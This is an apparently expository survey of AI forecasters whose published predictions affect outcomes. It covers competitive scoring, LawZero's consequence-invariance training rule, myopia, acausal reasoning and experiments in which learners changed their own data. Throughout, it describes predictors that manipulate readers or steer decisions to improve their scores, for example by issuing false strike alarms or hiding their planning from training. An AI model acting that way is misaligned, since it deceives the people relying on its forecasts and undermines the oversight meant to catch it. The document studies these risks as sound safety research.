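Two options are often too few. "Extra care" might mean a drug or an operation, and a predictor could still influence which one the doctors choose. In a similar example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, and a predictor could nudge the diner towards a cheaper dish by saying that the meal will disappoint. A more detailed list of actions leaves less room for influence, but a complete list could be enormous.

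The decision-maker can shorten the work by splitting the list of actions in half, asking for forecasts about each half, and repeating this with the better half. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions, and the paper proves that predictors still have an incentive to report truthfully when they are questioned repeatedly. The paper also describes a shortcut in which one predictor first forecasts which action the decision-maker will choose, and the competing predictors then compare that action with all the others as a group.

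### Testing the competition in simulation

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings supplied the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that the forecasts made look better. Ordinary training omits the gradient through the decision, but Hudson deliberately included it, so the model could improve its score by changing what the decision-maker did.

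One group of models trained only for accuracy. A second group competed against exact copies of themselves, which the program treated as fixed. In a third group, each model made two slightly different forecasts, with random parts of its network switched off each time, and the two forecasts competed.

The models trained for accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at about the same point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by steering the decision-maker away from that action. In both competing groups, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's utility kept rising.

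A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an exact copy reduced the steering about as well as removing the decision from the gradient. This is because the gradient has one part for making forecasts more accurate and another for changing the decision, and the second is multiplied by the difference between the model's score and its copy's, which is zero. That leaves the ordinary gradient step that leads to stable forecasts. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and by more. Hudson suggests that small disagreements helped because the model with the more accurate forecast gained by getting its action chosen and tested.

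The results held when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two competitors or first trained the models on historical data. They are good evidence that the method removes a steering incentive that gradient descent can find. They provide little evidence about a capable model that plans its answers, or about a real hospital. Hudson lists tests with real data as the next step.

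### When the predictors know different things

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true chances. An example from Chen and colleagues shows what can go wrong when they don't. A company is deciding whether to invest in solar or wind power, and the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert knows that solar's chance is really 1/3. The company will act on the expert's figures, and it pays the expert for improving on the current forecast, an arrangement that resembles zero-sum scoring.

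If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she agreed with the forecast for wind. If she says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns 2/9 on average for having corrected the solar forecast. This is under the quadratic score that Chen and colleagues use, which is equivalent to Brier's. She no longer gains just because an outcome is predictable, but she does gain by steering the company to the action she knows more about than her rival does.

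The rule of believing the most favourable forecast would remove her reason to lie in this case. The company would choose solar because of the mistaken 2/3, and she would earn her 2/9 for reporting truthfully. But solar is the worse investment. When forecasters make honest mistakes, a decision-maker who follows this rule tends to choose whichever action someone has overestimated most. Averaging the forecasts would also favour solar here, by 0.50 to 0.40.

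Hudson thinks the assumption is less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiment with two slightly different forecasts supports that. But those differences came from random noise in a single network. Two companies' models would differ much more if they had access to different medical records. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulate a closer case, in which learning agents hold different information and a decision market combines their reports. Their agents don't compete under Hudson's rule, so how well that rule works with unequal knowledge remains open.

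### When the predictors cooperate

Since the scores add up to zero, predictors can't all profit from a shared lie. Cooperation can even help the decision-maker. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works with any number of predictors if groups can coordinate, because the others can together expose a lie that a single dissenter couldn't. With the twelve predictors, two dissenters who both reported 0 for extra care would be enough to make the unit try it.

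That result assumes that each predictor's only goal is to maximize its own score. A shared lie doesn't lower the group's total score, since everyone still gets zero. If two predictors had another goal that favored leaving patients untreated, the scoring would deter them from lying together only because each could raise its own score by abandoning the lie while the other kept to it. Predictors that meet in thousands of similar cases might learn to pass up that gain.

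Copies that think alike could have the same problem without planning anything. An evidential decision theorist that expects its copy to give the same answer it does will expect a score of zero for every answer, true or false. A causal decision theorist treats the copy's answer as fixed, as the training program does, so it still gains by telling the truth. Developers could instead use two independently built models, which are less likely to act together, but those models wouldn't share the same knowledge as copies do.

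### What nobody learns about the other option

Competition gives predictors a strict reason to be accurate about the action taken, but much less reason to be accurate about the alternatives. Once the intensive-care unit gives a patient extra care, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A predictor could therefore put the risk without extra care at 0.21 instead of 0.90 and lose nothing. The unit would still make the right decision, but it would think the care lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of 70. That mistake could kill people if the unit had too few beds and had to choose between patients.

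A rival predictor can exploit some false forecasts about actions not taken. If the forecast for such an action is bad enough, the rival can make the action look attractive, get it chosen, and outscore the first predictor, even with a false forecast of its own. But this protection is weak in the hospital, because a rival could get the care withheld only by putting the risk without it below 0.20, which is further from the truth than 0.21 is. Under the log score, a rival could exploit a claim that death is certain without care, because that claim scores minus infinity when a patient survives, but it still couldn't exploit a claim of 99.9%.

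*Joint Scoring Rules* describes a decision rule that makes predictors report truthfully about every action. The decision-maker takes any action the predictors disagree about, and if they agree on every action, takes the one that looks best. If all the predictors know the exact chances, they agree, and the decision-maker takes the best action. But if one forecast differs by even a rounding error, that disagreement could lead the unit to withhold care.

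A more practical remedy is to randomise over only some of the actions. If predictors compete, a decision-maker can get truthful forecasts for several actions by choosing at random among those it would be willing to try if it knew the truth. With a single predictor, it would also have to risk terrible actions. The intensive-care unit could choose at random between two promising treatments and get reliable forecasts for both, but it would still have no reliable estimate of how many patients would die if it used neither.

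## Keeping outcomes out of the whole training process

A developer can score every forecast fairly and still reward influence when choosing which model to keep. Suppose a team saves two versions of the fuel AI during training, one that publishes 0.70 and one that publishes 1.00. The team tries each for a few months in similar towns and compares their average Brier penalties. The first has a penalty of 0.21 and the second 0.18, so the team keeps the second, which exaggerates, even if no training step rewarded exaggeration. If the team had instead tested both on old records from weeks without a bulletin, when the chance of a shortage was 0.50, the penalties would have been 0.29 and 0.50, and the team would have kept the first.

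Developers call such saved versions *checkpoints*, and choosing between them is one way for the effects of forecasts to get into training. The effects also enter directly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever answers led to good results, and more slowly through retraining, because the outcomes of earlier forecasts become data for later ones. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a rule that no training signal at any stage may depend on the downstream effects of deploying the predictor's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule *consequence invariance*.

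LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then make the prediction accurate by throwing the game.

### What the training may use

LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, has two main parts. A trained network, the *predictor*, gives the probability that a statement is true, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". Separate code, the *scaffold*, selects what to publish. Consequence invariance applies only to the predictor's training.

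Before training, software labels measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts and records everything else as a claim that somebody made. If a source says the Earth is flat, the predictor learns only that this source said so in a particular year, and it has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the data, since they had their own goals.

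The training target is a *Bayesian posterior*. It starts from a *prior*, P₀, which gives a probability to each possible account of how the world works, and raises or lowers each probability according to how well that account explains the fixed set of records, D. The target for a statement y in a context x is P₀(y | x, D). The training objective must be zero for a predictor that matches this target on every question, and positive for any other. Because D is fixed, publishing a forecast doesn't change the target.

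Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. The formal requirement is broader. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies whether those consequences have happened or developers only predict or want them.

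| Step in developing the fuel AI | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts against a fixed set of records | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on those records | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its error after deployment | No |
| Rewarding answers that users like | No |
| Rejecting a checkpoint because its bulletin would probably cause a shortage | No |
| Training the AI to estimate what its own bulletin would cause | Yes |
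| Adding newly observed shortages to the records for a later training run | Yes |

The rule forbids rewarding good effects as well as bad ones. For example, a developer may not train the predictor to prevent shortages, because a predictor rewarded for preventing them has an incentive to distort its forecasts. Any attempt to avoid harm has to be built into the scaffold.

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such an objective. The predictor first learns an account of the past from the records, then learns to forecast the future from that account. A stop-gradient between the two steps keeps forecast errors from changing the account of the past. Without it, training might change the AI's account of how drivers behaved last year because doing so improved the score of next year's forecasts.

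### Relabelling the future

A training signal can be indirect, so the paper adds a mathematical condition to the ban. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the underlying idea informally in *The Scientist AI*: a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained on the log score has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does.

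To make this precise, imagine relabelling the possible futures, so that each one takes the place of another. A relabelling σ qualifies if it leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question and every qualifying σ, where σy is the statement y after relabelling. An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives Q and its relabelled version σQ the same value. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

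Suppose an objective ranks one of two equally accurate predictors higher because that predictor's answers lead people to choose the left of two identical doors. Swapping left and right would reverse the ranking, so the objective fails the condition that such swaps make no difference. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior meets this condition. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also meets it, so the condition doesn't ensure accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail it because its errors are lopsided, so Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the objective and the training process but not on every predictor produced during training.

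Their main example has a number z that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up is whatever the predictor publishes, within a range from 0.25 to 0.75. Every forecast in that range is exactly right, as in Bob's leap, so a predictor could steer z to 10 without making an error, by publishing 0.75 whenever z was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. A predictor that is invariant under swapping up with down and z with −z can't do this. If it publishes 0.75 at −5, it must publish 0.25 at 5, whereas steering to 10 takes 0.75 at both.

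The condition still lets a predictor steer z to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist. The fuel example has no simple mirror image. Swapping "shortage" with "no shortage" and each forecast p with 1 − p would preserve the probabilities only if f(1 − p) equalled 1 − f(p), but at p = 0.70 these are 0.54 and 0.30. Many real events also lack a simple mirror image, so the plain ban on signals probably gives more protection in practice than the symmetry does. How the ban and the symmetry relate is still an open question, and the symmetry is hard to test from a predictor's answers.

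### Asking what each answer would cause

Training may not reward the predictor for its effects, but the predictor still has to know about them, or the published forecasts will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the published answer as a separate variable, Q̃, which the scaffold sets. The scaffold can ask for

Q(shortage | do(Q̃ = 0.50)),

the chance of a shortage if it published 0.50. The notation *do* marks an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it.

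Suppose the AI usually publishes high forecasts after refinery workers have voted to strike. A high forecast is then evidence of a strike vote, and shortages follow high forecasts partly because of those votes. If the scaffold sets the forecast itself, the number is not evidence of a vote, and it affects the predictor's answer only through what drivers do when they read it. Setting the published forecast may therefore change the predictor's estimates about the future, but not its estimates about the past.

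A well-trained predictor's answers follow the response function, giving 0.62 if the scaffold publishes 0.50, 0.70 if it publishes 0.70, and 0.50 if it publishes nothing. Each question has one right answer, whatever the scaffold eventually publishes. Together the answers form a conditional forecast in which the action is publication, so nobody has to list everything that drivers and petrol stations might do. Unlike the predictor in the intensive-care unit, this one gains nothing by distorting its answers, because no score depends on what the scaffold publishes.

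The scaffold then looks for an answer q that the predictor would still give after taking account of its publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

For the fuel bulletin, this answer is 0.70. The Covid example has no such answer, and the scaffold may then publish the number with the smallest gap between forecast and result. That number is about 0.50, which would be wrong by about 50 points. A health minister would learn more from the answers to the separate questions.

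Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also checks for harm. Its designers specify a harmful event, and the scaffold obtains the probability of that event if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It converts both to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. This check, the *guardrail*, is meant for cases like LawZero's example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin, but it could also block an honest forecast. If the designers listed fuel shortages as harmful, releasing 0.70 would raise the log-odds of a shortage from 0 to 0.85, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the bulletin from drivers even though the forecast was exactly right.

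Konek and Levinstein distinguished having a credence from the act of adopting it. LawZero's design makes a similar distinction between two components. The predictor holds the probabilities and the scaffold publishes them, an act that people can judge by its effects.

### Who picks the fixed point

In the bank-run example, three answers (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) match their own effects. The predictor can report this truthfully and has no incentive to favor one, but the newspaper's scaffold still has to choose which to publish. The design therefore moves the choice among these fixed points to the scaffold without removing it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. These could include how closely an answer matches its effects, how well calibrated the predictor is on the fixed records, or which answer has the lowest predicted harm.

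Explicit criteria can still let arbitrary details affect the outcome. All three bank forecasts match their effects perfectly, so that criterion can't decide between them. If the scaffold took the first match it found, the bank would probably survive if the search ran upwards from 0 and probably fail if it ran downwards from 1. Choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm would select 0.1, provided the designers had listed bank runs as harmful. But the designers would then again be deciding which outcome is better. Few people would object to that for a bank, but if an election had one self-fulfilling forecast for each candidate, the designers' rule would help to pick the winner.

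Fornasiere and colleagues suggested publishing the consistent answer that commits least about the future, a rule meant to be blind to consequences. They did not define "commits least", which can mean different things. If it means the least confident forecast, the newspaper publishes 0.6 and the bank is more likely than not to suffer a run. If it means the forecast that changes the future least, and the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.20, the newspaper publishes 0.1. The first reading reverses the accuracy-seeker's preference for certainty, but it still systematically favours unpredictable futures.

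Moving the choice has advantages. A regulator can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder with a preference encoded in a network's parameters. The scaffold can also run a query for every possible answer before publishing any, so it can detect when a question has several fixed points and withhold all of them. With ordinary retraining, a developer might never learn that the others existed.

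### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

All of this assumes that the predictor answers honestly. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training begins with a random network, which has no coherent goals, and aims at a target that has none either. The worry is what training might produce in between. Bengio and colleagues address it with a bound that applies at every stage of training:

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

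A predictor counts as dangerous if publishing the answers the guardrail lets through raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing.

- **R_shell** is about networks before training. Sort the networks that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by their training loss, and find the fraction of each band that is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
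- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band.

For example, if at most one network in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The bound holds because every trained predictor falls into some band, and in each band its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell.

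The difficult part is showing that the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly. The argument for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through the guardrail. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio argued similarly in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors.

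Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the fraction could be far larger. All 10,000 judgements come from one network, and a single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could produce every one of them. If one network in 100 had that misunderstanding, the dangerous fraction would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would generally conflict with what the network had learned from paraphrases, contradictions and other related statements.

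Consequence invariance makes a small C_bad plausible, because if no training signal depends on consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad rather than proving one. In the example above, if training multiplied the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, so it would not rule anything out.

The bound also measures harm by the posterior's estimates, not by what would happen. If the records don't show that alarming bulletins cause panic buying, a predictor whose bulletins cause it can count as safe. The paper excludes misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computation, and questions designed to trick the predictor. It also leaves aside agents built on the predictor and interactions between several predictors.

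The argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, which is its most important limit for self-fulfilling forecasts. A newspaper can help ruin a bank by publishing a single forecast of 0.9 that the bank will fail, even if the forecast contains no error. The scaffold has to prevent that kind of harm.

### Effects that no record shows

The scaffold can choose well only if the predictor can accurately predict what each answer would cause. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure this accuracy remains an open problem. The predictor's first training run uses records from before it published anything, so they don't show how drivers respond to its bulletins. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which a forecast affects its outcome. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events have operated in the past. If so, drivers'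 reactions to other forecasters' bulletins might be a good guide, unless drivers trust an AI more or less than they trusted those forecasters.

Suppose the predictor correctly estimates a 0.50 chance of a shortage without a bulletin but underestimates drivers' response to a forecast by half. It then puts the chance after a forecast of p at 0.46 + 0.2p. The scaffold publishes 0.575, because the predicted chance after that forecast is also 0.575, but the real chance becomes 0.65. This error of 7.5 points is still smaller than the counterfactual oracle's error of 12 points when its forecast is published. However, developers can check the counterfactual oracle's hidden answers against real weeks when nobody read them, while nothing in the same training run can correct the predictor's estimate of how drivers respond, because the rule keeps the results of deployment out of training.

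### From one run to the next

Developers may add those results to the records for a later run. This looks a lot like repeated retraining, though how similar it is depends on what the records contain. If they list only the shortages and not the bulletins, the next predictor may treat the 62% shortage rate that followed a bulletin of 0.50 as the ordinary chance of a shortage, and the scaffold will start from a wrong estimate.

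If the records also show what the AI published each time, the next predictor can learn the response function. Suppose shortages followed 62% of forecasts of 0.50 and 66.8% of forecasts of 0.62. A predictor that expects a straight-line response can calculate a slope of 0.4 and a fixed point of 0.70 without further rounds. In the bank-run example, given enough varied forecasts, it could find all three fixed points, while plain retraining would settle on one. This improves substantially on repeated retraining, but it requires careful records and enough variety in what the scaffold has published.

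A company can still select for low deployment error between training runs if it abandons designs whose forecasts did badly after release and builds its next model on those that did well. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection among the checkpoints of one run and ask for a neutral prior and neutral data, but their proofs cover only a single run. A company that sells forecasts can hardly ignore whether they come true. If it must compare released models, Boeken and colleagues' score, which penalizes only error, would be a safer basis than the Brier score, though using it would still violate the letter of LawZero's rule.

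### Goals that training never rewarded

A network might also develop an *inner optimiser*, an internal process that pursues a goal even though no training signal favoured that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous one would have to reveal itself in one of two ways. Its scheme might show up in the plain-language explanations the predictor can give for its answers, because the predictor assigns a probability to each statement in them. Otherwise, the process would have to distort many safety judgements in a coordinated way, which would raise the training loss and, according to the argument about R_shell, would be rare. They concede that the first check could miss beliefs the network never puts into words.

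The rarity of predictors with goals is not very reassuring by itself, since accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still finds them. The bound allows for this by comparing only predictors with similar losses. The risk then depends on whether training tends to find the ones with goals among equally accurate predictors. A network that predicts people has to model how they plan. If training can easily turn that ability into the network doing its own planning, C_bad could be large even though no training signal ever referred to consequences. The paper gives reasons to doubt this but no measurements.

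*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is more pessimistic, arguing that the Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failures as agentic AI and that Bengio's method for building it falls short for practical and theoretical reasons. The post responds to an earlier version of the proposal, so it does not assess the bound. No independent review of the bound has been found.

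Experiments could settle some of this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal paper, proposes some but reports no results, and none had turned up by early October 2026. The paper sets out what the software that sorts the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. It also rules out starting the predictor from an existing language model, though it suggests that developers could retrain one with the new objective and data as an early test of whether the method makes a difference.

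## Checking whether the trained predictor ignores its effects

A developer can follow LawZero's rule exactly and still not know how the trained predictor chooses its answers. The rule limits what training may reward, but many ways of answering can earn the same reward, and the network may have learned any of them. The differences between these ways appear only once people start to read the answers.

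### Policies that past records cannot separate

As Hudson and Treutlein pointed out, we can't tell from historical records how an oracle will answer once its answers have effects. Suppose the fuel AI learned from weeks without a bulletin, when the chance of a shortage was 0.50. At least four *policies*, or rules for turning questions into answers, fit those weeks equally well.

| How the fuel AI chooses its answer | Past week without a bulletin | Bulletin that drivers will read |
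|---|---|---|
| Estimates the chance if nobody reads a bulletin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Allows for drivers reading a bulletin, but assumes that it says 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Looks for a number that matches its own effects | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Looks for the number with the best expected Brier score | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All four have an average penalty of 0.25 on the old weeks, and a million more such weeks would not tell them apart. Hudson and Treutlein guess that training favours the simpler, honest policy. If they are right, the last one is less likely, but we still have no reason to prefer any one of the other three.

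Policies can also differ in what they do after answering. One may aim for the best expected accuracy when it makes the forecast, and another for accuracy once the outcome is known. Suppose the fuel AI forecasts a shortage on Monday, and on Wednesday a haulage company asks it where to send its tankers. Under the second policy, the AI would send them away from the forecast shortage so that Monday's forecast came true. Training on historical records gives the AI no chance to act after a forecast, so both policies score the same in training. Hudson and Treutlein think the first is obviously safer but are less sure how developers could select for it.

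### One answer at a time, or all of them together

A predictor is *myopic* if it chooses each answer only for that answer's accuracy. A non-myopic predictor also weighs how the answer will affect its other scores. For example, Emily's bribe in the summerhouse traded one bad answer for ten easier ones.

An AI can make the same trade over time. Suppose each weekly fuel bulletin contains eleven forecasts. One gives the chance that refinery workers will vote to strike, which is 0.10 whatever the AI publishes. The others give the chance of a shortage in each of ten towns, which is 0.70 if the AI publishes 0.70. If the AI publishes 0.90 for the strike vote, the government rations petrol the following week, which holds the chance of a shortage at 0.05 in every town.

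| Weekly Brier penalty | Strike forecast | Ten towns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest every week | 0.09 | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| False strike alarm every week | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |

An AI that minimises its penalty over the whole year raises a false alarm every week. A myopic AI, which considers one bulletin at a time, doesn't, because the false alarm adds 0.64 to this week's penalty and the rationing lowers only next week's.

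A non-myopic predictor's behaviour would depend on how it adds up its scores. Hudson and Treutlein note that one rewarded for total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions. One that minimises total inaccuracy does best if people stop asking it anything. Both have a reason to influence their users that is unrelated to fuel.

Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient. They find it at least plausible that ordinary training produces it, but they knew of no way to guarantee or test for it. Myopia also does not solve the original problem. An AI that considers only this week's forecast for one town can still publish 1.00, because doing so improves the score for that forecast.

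### When an answer is evidence of other answers

An answer can be linked to events it doesn't cause. The AI that writes this week's bulletin is the same model that wrote last week's, so its answer this week is good evidence of its answer last week. Researchers call this link *acausal* influence, and it can undo the benefit of myopia.

In the case of the eleven forecasts, suppose the AI is myopic but reasons like an evidential decision theorist. It reasons that if it raises a false alarm this week, it probably raised one last week too, so rationing is probably already in force. It therefore expects a penalty of 1.21 if it raises the alarm and 2.19 if it doesn't, so it raises the alarm. A myopic AI that reasons causally treats last week's bulletin as fixed. A false alarm then adds 0.64 to its penalty whether or not there is rationing, so it tells the truth.

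Hudson and Treutlein expect acausal predictors to be better at slow, subtle manipulation, because past and future copies of the predictor can in effect cooperate, and causal predictors to make more obvious self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments. Both are conjectures about systems that nobody has built, although a very simple learning algorithm has shown something like the acausal pattern.

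### How influence can pay without a gradient

Ordinary gradient steps don't reward influence, but *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor could still come to seek it: search over possible answers, selection of whole models by their results, generalisation from old records to live use, and training without gradients. Search could have this effect immediately, since a fuel AI with a good estimate of drivers' reactions would find the answer 1.00 on its first search.

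An auditor can look for selection in a company's records of which versions it kept and why. Search and generalisation are harder to rule out, because they could appear in a model even if its training followed every rule.

AI safety researchers disagree about how likely the generalisation route is. Some expect very accurate predictors to become *consequentialist*, meaning that they choose outputs for their effects. They argue that a network that predicts hard things has to make thousands of small decisions about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to continue, and that training shapes all of these decisions towards a single objective. Once the network could influence its readers, it would naturally use that ability for the same objective. It might need no practice, since a capable predictor could work out from general knowledge that some forecasts fulfil themselves.

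Sceptics reply that gradient descent passes through many half-competent planners before it reaches a finished one. A half-competent planner would sometimes mistake a training question for a live one, distort its answer to influence readers who don't exist, and lose accuracy. The gradient would then weaken whatever caused the distortion, and nothing would strengthen it. Sceptics add that good training scores are no evidence for planning in particular, because a network that does well in training could do anything afterwards, such as crash or print an unrelated picture.

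The first group answers that a planner clever enough to recognise when it is being trained would never make the telltale mistake. The sceptics reply that training would have to produce that cleverness before it removed the planning. They also think it is easier to learn not to plan such influence than to learn to plan it and hide it.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument for a network that learns only from fixed records and outputs a number directly. Their argument is weaker for forecasters built on modern language models. Developers already train those models to plan, for coding and other long tasks, so the ability to plan doesn't have to come from learning to forecast.

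### Learners that changed their own data

Experiments have tested the selection route on small learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms whose outputs change the data they later receive. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. They built two "unit tests", tiny problems in which a learner can perform better by changing its future data but fails the test if it does so.

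In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero, so the best prediction for each is always zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all the uncertainty about y₁ in the next round.

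Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss was the same.

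In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The experimenters set the learner to optimize only the present reward, so a myopic learner should defect every time and average −0.5. A learner that cooperates averages 0, but it fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve its situation later.

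A standard reinforcement-learning method passed the test on its own but failed again once population-based training was added. It failed even when the selection step came after every round and so compared only single-round scores. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, and that this earlier cooperation raises its current reward. The selection step thus favours cooperation for the same reason an evidential decision theorist would.

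To check this explanation, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. They used no selection step and gave no weight to future rewards. The learner settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with special starting conditions, and always defected without them. Still, the result shows that a learner that does no reasoning can behave as if it were reasoning acausally.

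Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, a rival gets the benefit because the learner has already moved to another copy. With swapping, the results of both tests returned to nearly normal, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

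Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. Usually only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Context swapping made no significant difference to these effects. Krueger and colleagues thought it was unsuitable for this simulation because the copies of the site become different over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

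The extra change in readers appeared only with recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. A developer who found no extra change when testing a weak model could therefore be wrong to expect none from a stronger one.

These learners were tiny compared with a modern forecaster, and the experimenters deliberately built the opportunity for influence into each environment. The results show that changing how developers select models can reveal an incentive that gradient descent had hidden, but not how often this happens in practice.

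Later work has acted on the warning more than it has reused the tests. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites the experiments as its example of selection, and LawZero's ban on choosing checkpoints by their effects after deployment rules out the kind of selection that caused the failures. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) covers language models whose outputs shape their own later training data, but it is about measuring the uncertainty in repeatedly retrained predictors and doesn't test whether they choose outputs for their effects. Searches up to early October 2026 found no published repeat of the unit tests on a language-model forecaster.

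### Forecasters built on language models

Developers now train language models specifically to forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, with the Brier score as its reward, on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and, in further runs, on another 100,000 generated by a program. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts per question had a Brier penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices.

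Reinforcement learning couldn't reward the model for influencing outcomes in this experiment, because every question had already resolved and the model's bets were only simulated. This kind of training could have rewarded influence if the forecasts had been published.

Extreme forecasts alone don't show that a predictor is steering the world to make it more predictable. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with one standard method, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1, even though the model could not have been steering anything. The share fell to 7.9% when they removed a step that rescaled the rewards for each question.

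Other tests have the same limit. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had penalties of 0.183 to 0.192, modestly better than always giving the base rate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a trained 8-billion-parameter forecaster on 449 Metaculus questions, where it beat several much larger models. The test left out questions about share prices and about other Metaculus forecasts. Leaving them out may have been sensible for measuring skill, but a published forecast could easily affect the answer to either kind of question.

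The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that published forecasts can influence outcomes in areas such as markets, but that existing evaluations don't yet establish such effects. Some evaluations replay historical data, and tests on future events are still pending. The survey also cites FutureWorld, a live training environment that rewards predictors according to real-world outcomes. If people acted on these predictors' forecasts before the questions resolved, the rewards would include the forecasts' effects.

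We have found no published experiment that shows a trained language model's answers to real readers, measures how they respond, and checks whether the answers exploit that response. Good scores on resolved questions don't show whether a model does this, because all four of the fuel AI's policies would earn good scores.

### A check with randomised forecasts

Developers could run such an experiment on a low-stakes question that repeats many times. Random fuel bulletins would cause real shortages, so suppose instead that a chain of bakeries publishes the chance that each shop will sell out of bread by noon. Customers come early when they expect a shop to sell out, and they respond to forecasts exactly as the drivers did. A shop's chance of selling out is 0.5 without a forecast and 0.42 + 0.4p after a forecast of p.

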